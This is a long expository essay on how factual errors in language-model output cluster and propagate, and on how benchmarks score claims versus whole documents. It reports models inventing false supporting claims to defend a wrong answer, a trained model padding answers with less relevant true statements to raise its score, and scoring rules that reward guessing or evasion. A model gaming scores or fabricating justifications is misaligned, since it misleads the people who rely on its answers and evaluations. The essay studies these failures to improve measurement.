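Zhao and colleagues also checked whether errors led to further errors. They marked each claim in a biography 0 if it was true and 1 if it was false, then calculated the *autocorrelation*, which measures how well one mark predicts the mark a given number of places later. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero at greater distances, so a claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one just before it was false.

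It would be easy to conclude that errors barely cluster, but the calculation can't show that. The formula for claims *k* places apart is:

autocorrelation = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) / Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*ₜ is the mark of claim *t*, and *x̄* is the average mark in that biography. Subtracting *x̄* removes any difference between biographies before the comparison.

Suppose half of a model's biographies have an error rate of 1% and the other half 20%, with the errors scattered at random within each biography. The autocorrelation is close to zero, but the intraclass correlation is about 0.1. If each biography has 60 claims, about 27% of the biographies have no errors, whereas the independence formula would predict 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether errors trigger other errors nearby, and their method suits that question, but it can't show whether some documents are worse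 throughout.

Other work indicates that false claims cluster in some responses. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) estimates how much the error rate differs between responses from eleven open models, all small by current standards, after allowing for a claim's position. For Qwen3-8B, the odds that a claim was false were more than three times as high in a response one standard deviation worse than typical. If a typical response had 30% false claims, that response would have 58%, and one standard deviation better than typical would mean 12%. For biographies, the range would be wider, from 76% to 6%. This spread can include the effects of an early error as well as a hard topic.

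Chakrabarti also compared each claim with the one before it. Qwen3-8B's claims were false 65% of the time after a false claim and 23% of the time after a true one, a correlation of about 0.4 between consecutive claims. To account for some topics being harder than others, Chakrabarti then excluded responses that were entirely true or entirely false. The rates became 50% and 29%, and the correlation fell to about 0.2.

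So a good part of the dependence came from responses that were entirely true or entirely false. The remaining 0.2 isn't a clean measure of propagation, because the mixed responses still differ in difficulty and an entirely false response may itself result from propagation.

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models 600 long questions, each of which called for five facts about one topic. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, accuracy fell from 45% to 24%. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe this as momentum, in which errors cascade. But half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed. Four correct facts suggest that the topic is easy, so such runs would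 appear even if no answer influenced the next.

Accuracy also fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The question fixed the order, so the drop did not come from models choosing to start with the facts they could answer best. Most models did somewhat better when given the same questions one at a time, which suggests that combining the questions caused some of the errors. Later questions may also have been harder.

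Invented references in published papers cluster strongly. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 invented citations in 53 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. At least 27 of those papers had two or more, and four had between 4 and 13. If the 100 citations had been spread at random over the 4,841 papers that GPTZero examined, they would have landed in about 99 papers, and only about one paper would have had more than one. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 invented references in 14 papers, seven of them in a single paper.

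Among the papers with an invented citation, roughly half had another, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the remaining references. This only partly answers the question that divided Jessica and the NeurIPS board, because the figures are not evidence about the experiments. The clustering probably has more to do with authors than with models, since some authors let AI write their references and did not check them, while others never used it for that.

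### When one error leads to the next

The best-known evidence that one false claim can lead to others comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023). *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connections between flights. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before any reasoning, then defended the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked separately whether such supporting claims were true, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

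A lack of knowledge can't explain those errors. The models gave a wrong answer first, then produced false claims to fit it. Asking them to think step by step removed the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Many current models reason before they answer, so this problem matters less than it did. But when the tested models still got the answer wrong after thinking step by step, they usually made further false claims in their reasoning.

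In later experiments for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as words came up. To test how earlier errors affect later steps, they replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. They scored each new addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total lost nothing. Models still performed worse at the hundredth step when their history contained more errors.

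Much larger models had the same weakness, although they handled a long history well when it contained no errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm.

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that errors make later errors more likely even when no answer depends on another. In one of their tasks, a model replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G), so each correct letter depends only on the prompt. When they inserted errors into the letters already written, the next letter was more likely to be wrong, and when they corrected errors, it was more likely to be right. Inserting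 errors had the larger effect. Errors anywhere in the earlier text had about twice the effect of errors in the last ten letters. Length also reduced accuracy independently, but nearly all of that drop came within the first 67 letters.

Across the main tasks, models that had got 15% of earlier items wrong got the next one right only about half the time. That figure probably overstates how much earlier errors cause later ones. Some problems are harder than others, and the scoring compares items by position, so one skipped item can make every later one count as wrong.

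Zhao and colleagues tried the same kind of alteration on biographies and found almost no effect on later sentences. They changed facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The changes lowered the first sentence's accuracy from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence was 91.5% accurate, compared with 92.0% without the changes. Everything after the first sentence was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% without them.

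The results differ mainly because the tasks do. A wrong date of birth has little effect on the rest of a biography, since Ford's films are the same whichever day he was born. But any explanation of why 9677 is not prime must be false, because 9677 is prime. Running totals and DNA sequences are repetitive, so a model that continues the pattern of its earlier output may also continue the errors. Propagation is therefore more likely when later text must justify, extend or imitate earlier text. Exhaustion is more likely when a task asks for many loosely related facts from memory, and differences in difficulty will appear in any set of tasks that mixes famous and obscure subjects. A legal brief can contain all three. A misread precedent at the start of an argument can distort everything that follows, while an invented case in a list of citations need not affect the next one.

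For open-ended prompts, Chakrabarti tried to interrupt propagation by comparing a model with a larger one. After the first false claim, the method made the smaller model less likely to choose words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. This cut the share of later claims that were false by 35–74%. The result is consistent with propagation, but the larger model's better knowledge may explain some of the improvement.

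### Research agents

Research agents plan a series of searches, read the results and write a report. Propagation should be a particular danger for them, because an early mistake can send later searches in the wrong direction. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six of these agents on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 tasks. They chose most of the tasks because two other agents had made many errors on them. Between 10% and 15% of the six agents' claims had no support in anything the agents had retrieved.

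Few planned steps rested on an earlier false claim, ranging from 0.2% for Perplexity's agent to 1.8% for Qwen's. (Grok's agent did not reveal its plans.) This measure leaves out false claims that led only to other false claims, so Zhan and colleagues also looked for false claims that followed logically from earlier ones. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started such chains came in the first third of the work. This method may overstate how often one false claim led to another, because a later claim may only restate the earlier one, or both may come from the same misread page.

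The effect of difficulty was easier to see. When Zhan and colleagues selected the error-prone tasks, they kept 75% of the candidates about geography and the environment but a much smaller share of those about science and technology. They put this down to obscure subject matter, though there were few geography questions.

They also wrote 25 unanswerable questions by changing a detail in answerable ones. An agent that doesn't notice a question is unanswerable can search competently and still deliver a report whose main conclusion is false. Gemini's agent recognised none of the 25 as unanswerable in two attempts at each. Salesforce's recognised 80% of them, but it answered none of the 25 answerable questions correctly.

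## How far apart are the two error rates when both are measured?

If false claims cluster, fewer documents should fail than the independence formula predicts. Measuring the difference requires tests that report both error rates for the same documents, along with the number of claims in each document. Few tests do this, and the most complete results are for medical questions.

### Medical answers and their sources

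Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, asked five language models 1,200 medical questions and had them cite web pages to support their answers. GPT-4 had written the questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic's guides for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask for advice about their symptoms. Their tool, SourceCheckup, uses GPT-4 to split each response into statements and compare every statement with every page the response cites. A statement counts as supported if at least one of those pages backs it, and a response counts as fully supported if all of its statements are supported.

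Wu and colleagues measured support because doctors may disagree about whether a medical claim is true, whereas a reader can check whether a page supports it. An unsupported statement may be true, so their rates are not rates of false claims. The two rates can still be compared because both measure lack of support, one among statements and the other among whole responses.

GPT-4 with web search did best. Its responses averaged 6.2 statements, and 69.4% of the statements were supported. If statements were independent, about 10% of responses would have been fully supported, but 54.3% were.

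| Model | Statements per response | Statements supported | Responses fully supported | Prediction if independent | Prediction at a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 6.2 | 69% | 54% | 10% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 4.2 | 42% | 23% | 3% | 24% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.9 | 25% | 14% | 0.5% | 13% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.4 | 22% | 12% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 | 14% | 8% | 0.3% | 7% |

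The last two columns show the share of fully supported responses predicted by the independence formula and the beta-binomial model, using the average number of statements. The independence formula predicts far too few for every model tested. With an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the beta-binomial prediction is within six percentage points of the measured share for all five, and fitting each one separately gives correlations between 0.56 and 0.70.

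Those correlations are very high. At 0.6, a response with one unsupported statement is likely to have several. But much of the correlation has little to do with a model knowing more about some subjects than others.

GPT-4 with web search cited no source in more than 20% of its responses, although the prompt asked for sources. Every statement in such a response counts as unsupported, so one failure to cite sources produces about six unsupported statements. If exactly 20% of responses lacked sources and they were as long as the others, then about 87% of statements in the remaining responses were supported, and 68% of those responses were fully supported. If each statement's support were independent of the others, 41% would be fully supported. The gap is still large, but the correlation needed to explain it drops from 0.7 to about 0.4.

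The four models without web access nearly always gave sources, but many of the links did not work. Only 41% of Gemini Pro's led to a valid page. A response with only dead links fails on every statement, just like one with no links.

Differences in response length explain a little more. Wu and colleagues' confidence interval for the average length implies that responses from GPT-4 with web search varied by about three statements above or below the average. That variation would by itself raise the independence prediction from 10% to somewhat under 20%.

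GPT-4 with web search cited sources that fully supported close to 80% of its responses to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only around 30% of its responses to the Reddit questions. Wu and colleagues point out that one page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need several sources.

How the tool splits sentences also matters. According to one response, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women with a certain gene variant develop disease from iron overload. SourceCheckup split that sentence into two statements. A page that supports one very probably supports the other, so the split adds a statement but little separate chance of failure. A grader that divides text more finely will therefore tend to find more clustering in the same responses.

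*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the later, published version of the study, found a similar result for a newer model. It tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported and nearly half of responses were not fully supported. If unsupported statements occurred independently of one another, only 11% of responses would be fully supported, assuming GPT-4o's responses were as long as GPT-4's. At ten statements per response, the figure would be 3%.

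A warning to doctors about these systems based on the independence formula would therefore have been greatly exaggerated. Quoting only the 30% would have been closer to the truth, though still too optimistic.

### ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, gives two error rates for answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access looked for factual errors and classed them as minor or major. OpenAI also charts the number of correct claims per response, from which readers can calculate the total number of claims.

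| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Claims per response | Responses with any error, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.5 | 29% |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 6.5 | 48% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 8.8 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 7.8 | 66% |

GPT-5 Thinking and o3 reason at length before they answer, and the other two models respond more quickly. All four could browse the web.

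The two rates for GPT-5 Thinking in the top row count different things. The 4.5% counts both minor and major errors, while the 4.8% counts only responses with a major error. A response with three minor errors therefore adds to the claim rate but not to the response rate. The share of responses with any error must be at least 4.8% and could be several times higher, so the top row is not evidence that nearly all of the model's errors are clustered in one response in twenty.

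Because of this mismatch, the figures can't show how much the errors cluster. For o3, 22% of responses contained a major error. Independent errors would produce that rate if about 22% of incorrect claims were major, while errors with an intraclass correlation of about a third would produce it if half were major. Both explanations fit equally well, and OpenAI does not report the share of errors that were major.

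The two rates also rank o3 and GPT-4o differently. GPT-4o made slightly more errors per claim, but o3 had more responses with a major error. These differences are small and may be due to chance. But o3 made about one more claim per response, and if errors were independent, we would expect the same reversal from the extra claims alone.

GPT-5 Thinking's error rate per claim was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with a major error was 78% lower, at 4.8% compared with 22.0%. If errors were independent and the same share of them were major in both models, the drop in the claim rate would have reduced the response rate only to about 7%. Either a smaller share of GPT-5 Thinking's errors were major, or they fell in fewer responses. In both cases, someone who relies on whole answers gained more from the new model than the claim rate suggests.

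OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, uses the same pair of measures and presents the main results as charts. The news site Aigazine gives these values:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine is a secondary source, but the response-level error rates it reports roughly match OpenAI's claim in its GPT-5.2 announcement of 30% fewer responses with errors. OpenAI also said there that it ran the models at their highest reasoning effort with a search tool, so people who use lower settings may see more errors.

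If Aigazine's values are right, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1% between August and December, while its response-level error rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The model itself may have changed, since OpenAI compares against the latest versions of its older models, but an update is unlikely to have moved the two rates in opposite directions. A change in the test is more likely, such as different prompts, longer answers or a grader that splits answers into more claims.

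The upper limit *np* supports this. It holds only if GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses averaged at least seven claims, even if every error was major and no two fell in the same response. If one error in five was major, the average must have been about 36 or more. Comparing either rate across the two cards would therefore be a mistake.

The GPT-5.2 card also states that, with browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in less than 1% of claims in each of five fields, including law and finance. At a 1% rate, the share of 50-claim legal memos with an error could range from 1%, if every claim in the affected memos is wrong, to 50%, if no memo has more than one error. The card gives no figure for whole responses in those fields.

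OpenAI has since changed its measures again. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) report how often a response contains any error, including minor ones. This is the document failure rate in its strict sense, which the GPT-5 card lacked. The test uses conversations in which a user had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model, so both cards also report how often a model repeats that mistake.

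Conversations that users flag for errors are not typical. Suppose a model makes an error in half of the hardest 2% of conversations and in 1% of the rest. It fails about 2% of conversations overall, and half of those failures come from the hard ones. If users flag every failure and a new model with the same error rates answers the flagged conversations, it will fail about 26% of them. This failure rate is thirteen times higher only because hard conversations now make up half of the test. OpenAI expects the rates on flagged conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against treating the two as equivalent.

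Another drawback of flagging is that users can only flag errors they notice, and a well-made fabrication like *Harlow v. Pine County* is the kind they miss.

The flagged conversations are better suited to comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors on them than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons may make the later models look better than they are, because a set built from earlier models' mistakes is likely to contain those models' particular weaknesses. Neither card gives a claim rate for these conversations, so they can't show how the two rates are related.

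### Clinical notes

For clinical notes, the error rate per claim is known, but the rate per document has to be calculated. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, nearly all with notes that GPT-4 wrote or revised. Each experiment used the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, for a total of 450 notes averaging 29 sentences each. Two doctors marked each sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

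Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated. Eighty-four of these were classed as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

Asgari and colleagues do not report how many notes contained a hallucination, although they could have counted them from their reviewers' labels. If hallucinations occurred independently, about 35% of notes would have had at least one, and about 17% a major one. If no note had more than one, the figures would be at their highest, 42% and 19%.

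The results of individual experiments narrow this down. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. This step was meant to organise the details precisely, but the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total across all 450 notes. Those 54 can have spoiled at most 25 notes, so the overall failure rate can't have been above 36%. Treating that experiment separately also lowers the failure rate predicted by assuming independence, from 35% to 31%.

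The errors here cluster in a different way, in the output of one bad workflow, so the 1.47% rate doesn't describe any system a doctor would use. The 18 experiments include one in which clinicians wrote the notes and another in which GPT-4 revised a deliberately bad note.

The best workflows produced so few major hallucinations that it hardly matters whether they clustered in the same notes. One workflow produced a single major hallucination in 25 notes, so 4% of its notes contained one. Another produced two, which were in either one or two notes. The main uncertainty comes from the small sample, since one bad note in 25 is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

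The workflow with one major hallucination also left out ten things that could have changed a patient's care, so up to ten of its notes may have lacked something important. The other workflow had no such omissions, and at most two of its notes had any major fault. A patient should prefer the second workflow, even though it had more major hallucinations.

Human-written notes are no better by this standard. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. If those errors occurred independently, about 63% of the notes would contain at least one. The earlier study may have counted errors differently, so the comparison with GPT-4 is rough. Still, a hospital that required every note from a system to be perfect would hold it to a standard its own doctors don't meet.

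### Predicting one rate from the other

The claim rate is a fairly good guide to which system is better when the systems answer the same questions at similar length. Wu and colleagues' five models rank in the same order whether scored by statement or by response. OpenAI's four models do too, except for the near tie between o3 and GPT-4o.

The per-claim error rate is a poor guide to how many documents will fail, because the correlation that links the two rates varies widely between tasks. It is about 0.6 in SourceCheckup, but the fitted value for the speech recogniser described earlier is only about 0.06. If 1.47% of the sentences in a set of clinical notes were hallucinated, about 5% of the notes would fail at SourceCheckup's correlation, 22% at the recogniser's, and 35% if errors were independent. A hospital would make very different decisions at 5% and at 35%, but it cannot tell from the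 1.47% alone which to expect.

A prediction that assumes independence is not a safe upper estimate of the number of failures, even though it was too high for both the medical answers and the speech recogniser. The system that answered questions on European data protection law failed more than ten times as often per answer as per claim, so its errors cannot have clustered much unless its answers were long. The only safe upper estimate is *np*, which is often too high to be useful for long documents.

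Someone who has measured both rates for one task can reasonably reuse the resulting correlation for a similar system if the task, grader and approximate document length are the same. SourceCheckup's results support this, since one value fits five quite different models. They don't support reusing it for long reports, because the responses averaged only three to six statements, and two error patterns that look alike over six statements can differ widely over two hundred.

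Differences in output length can change how systems rank. A model that writes twice as much as its rival can be more accurate per claim and still produce fewer documents without a fabricated claim.

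## What do factuality benchmarks count, and what do they leave out?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Factuality benchmarks mostly score each claim in a response, the response as a whole, or a short answer to a question about one fact. Only a score for whole responses measures the document failure rate directly.

### Averages over claims

Most methods for scoring claims derive from FActScore. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) asked language models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the fraction of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it wrote, excluding prompts it declined to answer. InstructGPT scored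 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%.

FActScore averages over biographies, so a short one counts as much as a long one. A biography loses points only if it contains an unsupported or irrelevant fact, so the document failure rate is at least 100% minus the score, even when lengths differ. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% implies that between 41.7% and 100% of its biographies contained such a fact.

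FActScore gives every fact the same weight. Min and colleagues state this assumption, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, repeats it. In a discharge note, a wrong dose would lower the score by the same amount as a wrong ward number. FActScore also does not penalize omissions. One biography of Mary I of England scores well although it never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

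LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics, extended this approach beyond biographies in 2024. Its grader, SAFE, uses a language model to split a response into claims, reword the vague ones, drop the irrelevant ones and search Google for evidence about the rest. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted many statements that nobody could usefully check, such as "3.2 is a number" and a comparison of a beetroot pigment to a superhero's cape. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that outside evidence could confirm or refute. 93% of the time, human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's.

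Average accuracy depends on how finely a grader splits the text. SAFE split one description of Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last claim were false, the description would score 75%, but it would score 0% if the grader treated it as a single claim. All-or-nothing scoring would fail the document in both cases.

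VeriScore uses the F1@K formula from SAFE, which gives credit for the number of supported claims as well as for accuracy. Let *n* be the number of claims in a response, *S* the number that evidence supports, and *K* the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer.

precision *P* = *S* / *n*

recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

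A model's VeriScore on a type of task is its average F1@K over all responses. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per response across all the models they tested, so adding models to the comparison can change a response's score.

Suppose a legal memo makes 100 claims, 99 of them true, and the other cites *Harlow v. Pine County*, the invented case. If *K* is 80, precision is 0.99, recall is 1 and F1@K is 0.995, even though the invented citation could get the memo's author sanctioned. A memo with 79 claims, all true, scores slightly less, 0.994, because it is one claim short of *K*. A memo with 50 claims, all true, scores only 0.77.

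A writer can also raise average accuracy by adding true claims without removing the false one. If the writer adds 100 more true claims to the memo, its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, but it still cites *Harlow*.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they used VeriScore to train a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Trained for accuracy alone, the model averaged 30.0 supported and 10.1 unsupported claims per response. Adding a small reward for the number of supported claims raised these averages to 38.3 and 10.5. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.5%, even though the responses contained slightly more unsupported claims. The model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts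 about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues later added a reward for relevance, which largely solved that problem. They also replaced recall with the number of supported claims, because they consider *K* "semi-arbitrary". This count is clearer, but its average still doesn't show how many responses have no unsupported claims.

### All-or-nothing scores

FACTS Grounding fails a response for a single unsupported claim. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,719 requests, each with a source text of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use nothing else. Three language models then judged whether the source supported every claim that needed support. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the three judges.

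A strict rule can reward evasion, because the safest response says almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model might reply only that the company faced challenges, which is true but useless. FACTS Grounding therefore also fails a response if all three judges agree that it does not properly address the request. This lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash out of first place, as its score fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at 83.6%. A single judge can still keep an evasive response from failing this check, so a model may gain by omitting doubtful material that a good answer would include.

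*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests and the one-claim rule but used two newer judges with different instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best Grounding score in the December 2025 results, 74.2%, so even the leader failed about a quarter of the requests. Because the judging changed, the fall from 83.6% does not show that models got worse. Newer models have since replaced those in the table.

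FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests that make up the FACTS Score. The other three cover questions about images, recall of single facts, and web search.

| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 69.6% |
| o3 | 52.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 69.9% |

o3 scores just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overall, but it passed only 36% of the Grounding requests, compared with 62% for Claude and 70% for Gemini Flash. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to summarise contracts.

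Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a leaderboard that also scores whole documents. Models summarise texts, a grading model checks each summary for anything the text does not support, and the leaderboard reports the share of summaries that fail. This is a document failure rate, but summaries are fairly easy because the model is given its only source and doesn't have to find the right cases, as it would when writing a legal brief. Jacovi and colleagues designed FACTS Grounding partly to cover a wider range of requests than summaries.

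Organisations can apply the strict rule to their own systems. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing workflow developed at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and piloted on four applications, including chatbots for finance and procurement. To measure accuracy, the workflow splits a response into sentences, discards headings and other text not worth checking, and compares each remaining claim with the organisation's documents. The whole response counts as inaccurate if any claim is unsupported, but reviewers can still see the verdict on each claim.

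Tan and colleagues do not set a universal pass mark, because an accuracy score high enough for a low-risk use may be too low for a high-risk one. They piloted the workflow with only eight testers and about 180 test cases to see whether it was practical, not whether its verdicts were correct.

### Short answers and the incentive to guess

SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of questions that each have one short correct answer. A grader marks each response as right, wrong or not attempted. FACTS Parametric, the FACTS test of recall, uses much the same system. Short answers are easy to grade, but they can't show how errors add up or cluster in a document.

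These tests do show how much an accuracy figure can leave out. In the table below, the SimpleQA results come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) and the others from Cheng and colleagues. For FACTS Parametric, the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and non-answers, so it may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
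|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| FACTS Parametric | GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% |
| FACTS Parametric | Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 70% | 14% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5 Thinking Mini. For every 100 questions, it gives two more right answers but also 49 more wrong ones. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast are about equally accurate, but Grok gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

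OpenAI argues that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. If a model does not know someone's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than no answer, so developers who compete on accuracy have a reason to build models that guess.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much of the hallucination in current models it explains is less certain, because o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking Mini differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. OpenAI traces hallucinations to the way models learn to predict text, and says evaluations do not directly cause them. It proposes that the main benchmarks penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, since a few specialised tests would have little influence beside hundreds that reward guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of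 factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, already deducts points for wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The incentive to guess also exists in long documents when F1@K is the score. As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2*S* / (*n* + *K*)

Suppose *K* is 80 and a model always gets 40 relevant facts right. If it states only those, it scores 80/120, or 0.67. If it adds 40 claims that each have a 50% chance of being true, an average of 60 of its 80 claims will be supported, for a score of 120/160, or 0.75. The second response scores higher even though about 20 of its claims are false.

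While a response has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding another claim raises its expected F1@K score if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. The score cannot exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 50%. A model that maximised F1@K would therefore include some claims that were more likely false than true.

FActScore does not measure recall, so it encourages brevity. As Chen and colleagues point out, a response with one correct fact scores as highly as one with 50 correct facts. All-or-nothing scoring encourages brevity even more strongly. A lawyer about to file a brief would want that incentive, provided that something like the FACTS rule against evasion keeps the brief from becoming useless.

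### Why designers chose averages

Min and colleagues chose an average because a rule that requires every fact to be right would hide large differences in accuracy. In their opening example, one biography has 66.7% of its facts right and another has 10%, yet both would score zero under that rule. About 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote also mixed supported and unsupported facts.

This argument was strong in 2023. Biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and models got between 42% and 72% of them right, so a strict rule would probably have failed almost every biography and made it impossible to rank the models. The argument is weaker for systems that are already accurate. At 99% accuracy, about 70% of 35-claim documents contain no errors if errors are independent, so a strict rule can still distinguish better systems from worse ones. Averages remain more informative on very hard questions.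 Chen and colleagues describe a recent set of prompts, FACTORY, on which leading models get only about 40% of claims right.

An average also has the advantage of using more of the data, which usually reduces the effect of chance. How much this helps depends on how common errors are and whether they cluster. The next table shows how many documents a tester would need from each of two systems for the expected difference between them to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. The last row uses the beta-binomial model with an intraclass correlation of 0.1.

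| False claims in the two systems | Claims per document | Errors | Documents needed, using the average | Documents needed, all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 50 | Independent | About 7 | About 900 |
| 2% and 3% | 20 | Independent | About 100 | About 120 |
| 2% and 3% | 20 | Clustered | About 280 | About 200 |

For inaccurate systems that write long documents, average accuracy is a far more efficient measure than all-or-nothing scoring, because nearly every document fails and the failures carry little information. This advantage almost disappears for accurate systems. When errors are concentrated in a few documents, all-or-nothing scoring can be more efficient, because those documents can distort the average but each counts as only one failure.

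Averages are also thought to make faults easier to diagnose. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. A pass or fail mark for each biography could not have shown where in the text the errors were.

But this is a reason to record a verdict on every claim, and both rates can be calculated from those verdicts. Human checkers labelled every fact in the biographies for about $4 per biography. Counting the biographies with no unsupported facts would have added almost nothing to that cost. Kaleidoscope keeps the claim verdicts and also applies the strict rule.

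### What is missing

An average over claims doesn't show how errors are spread among documents, which anyone who relies on whole documents needs to know. Some tests from 2026 do provide this information. *AgenticFinBench* and the study of answers about European data protection law report rates for both claims and whole responses, while OpenAI's latest system cards report only the rate for whole responses.

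Few of these tests use documents as long as the ones people sign. The biographies in FActScore averaged about 110 to 155 words. FACTS Grounding allows source texts of up to 32,000 tokens, but they average only 2,500, and some requests are as simple as "What are some tips on saving money?" DeepHalluBench comes closer because its research agents write full reports. But its main figures are shares of claims, not of whole reports, and its tasks are mostly hard, so it can't show how often an ordinary report is error-free.

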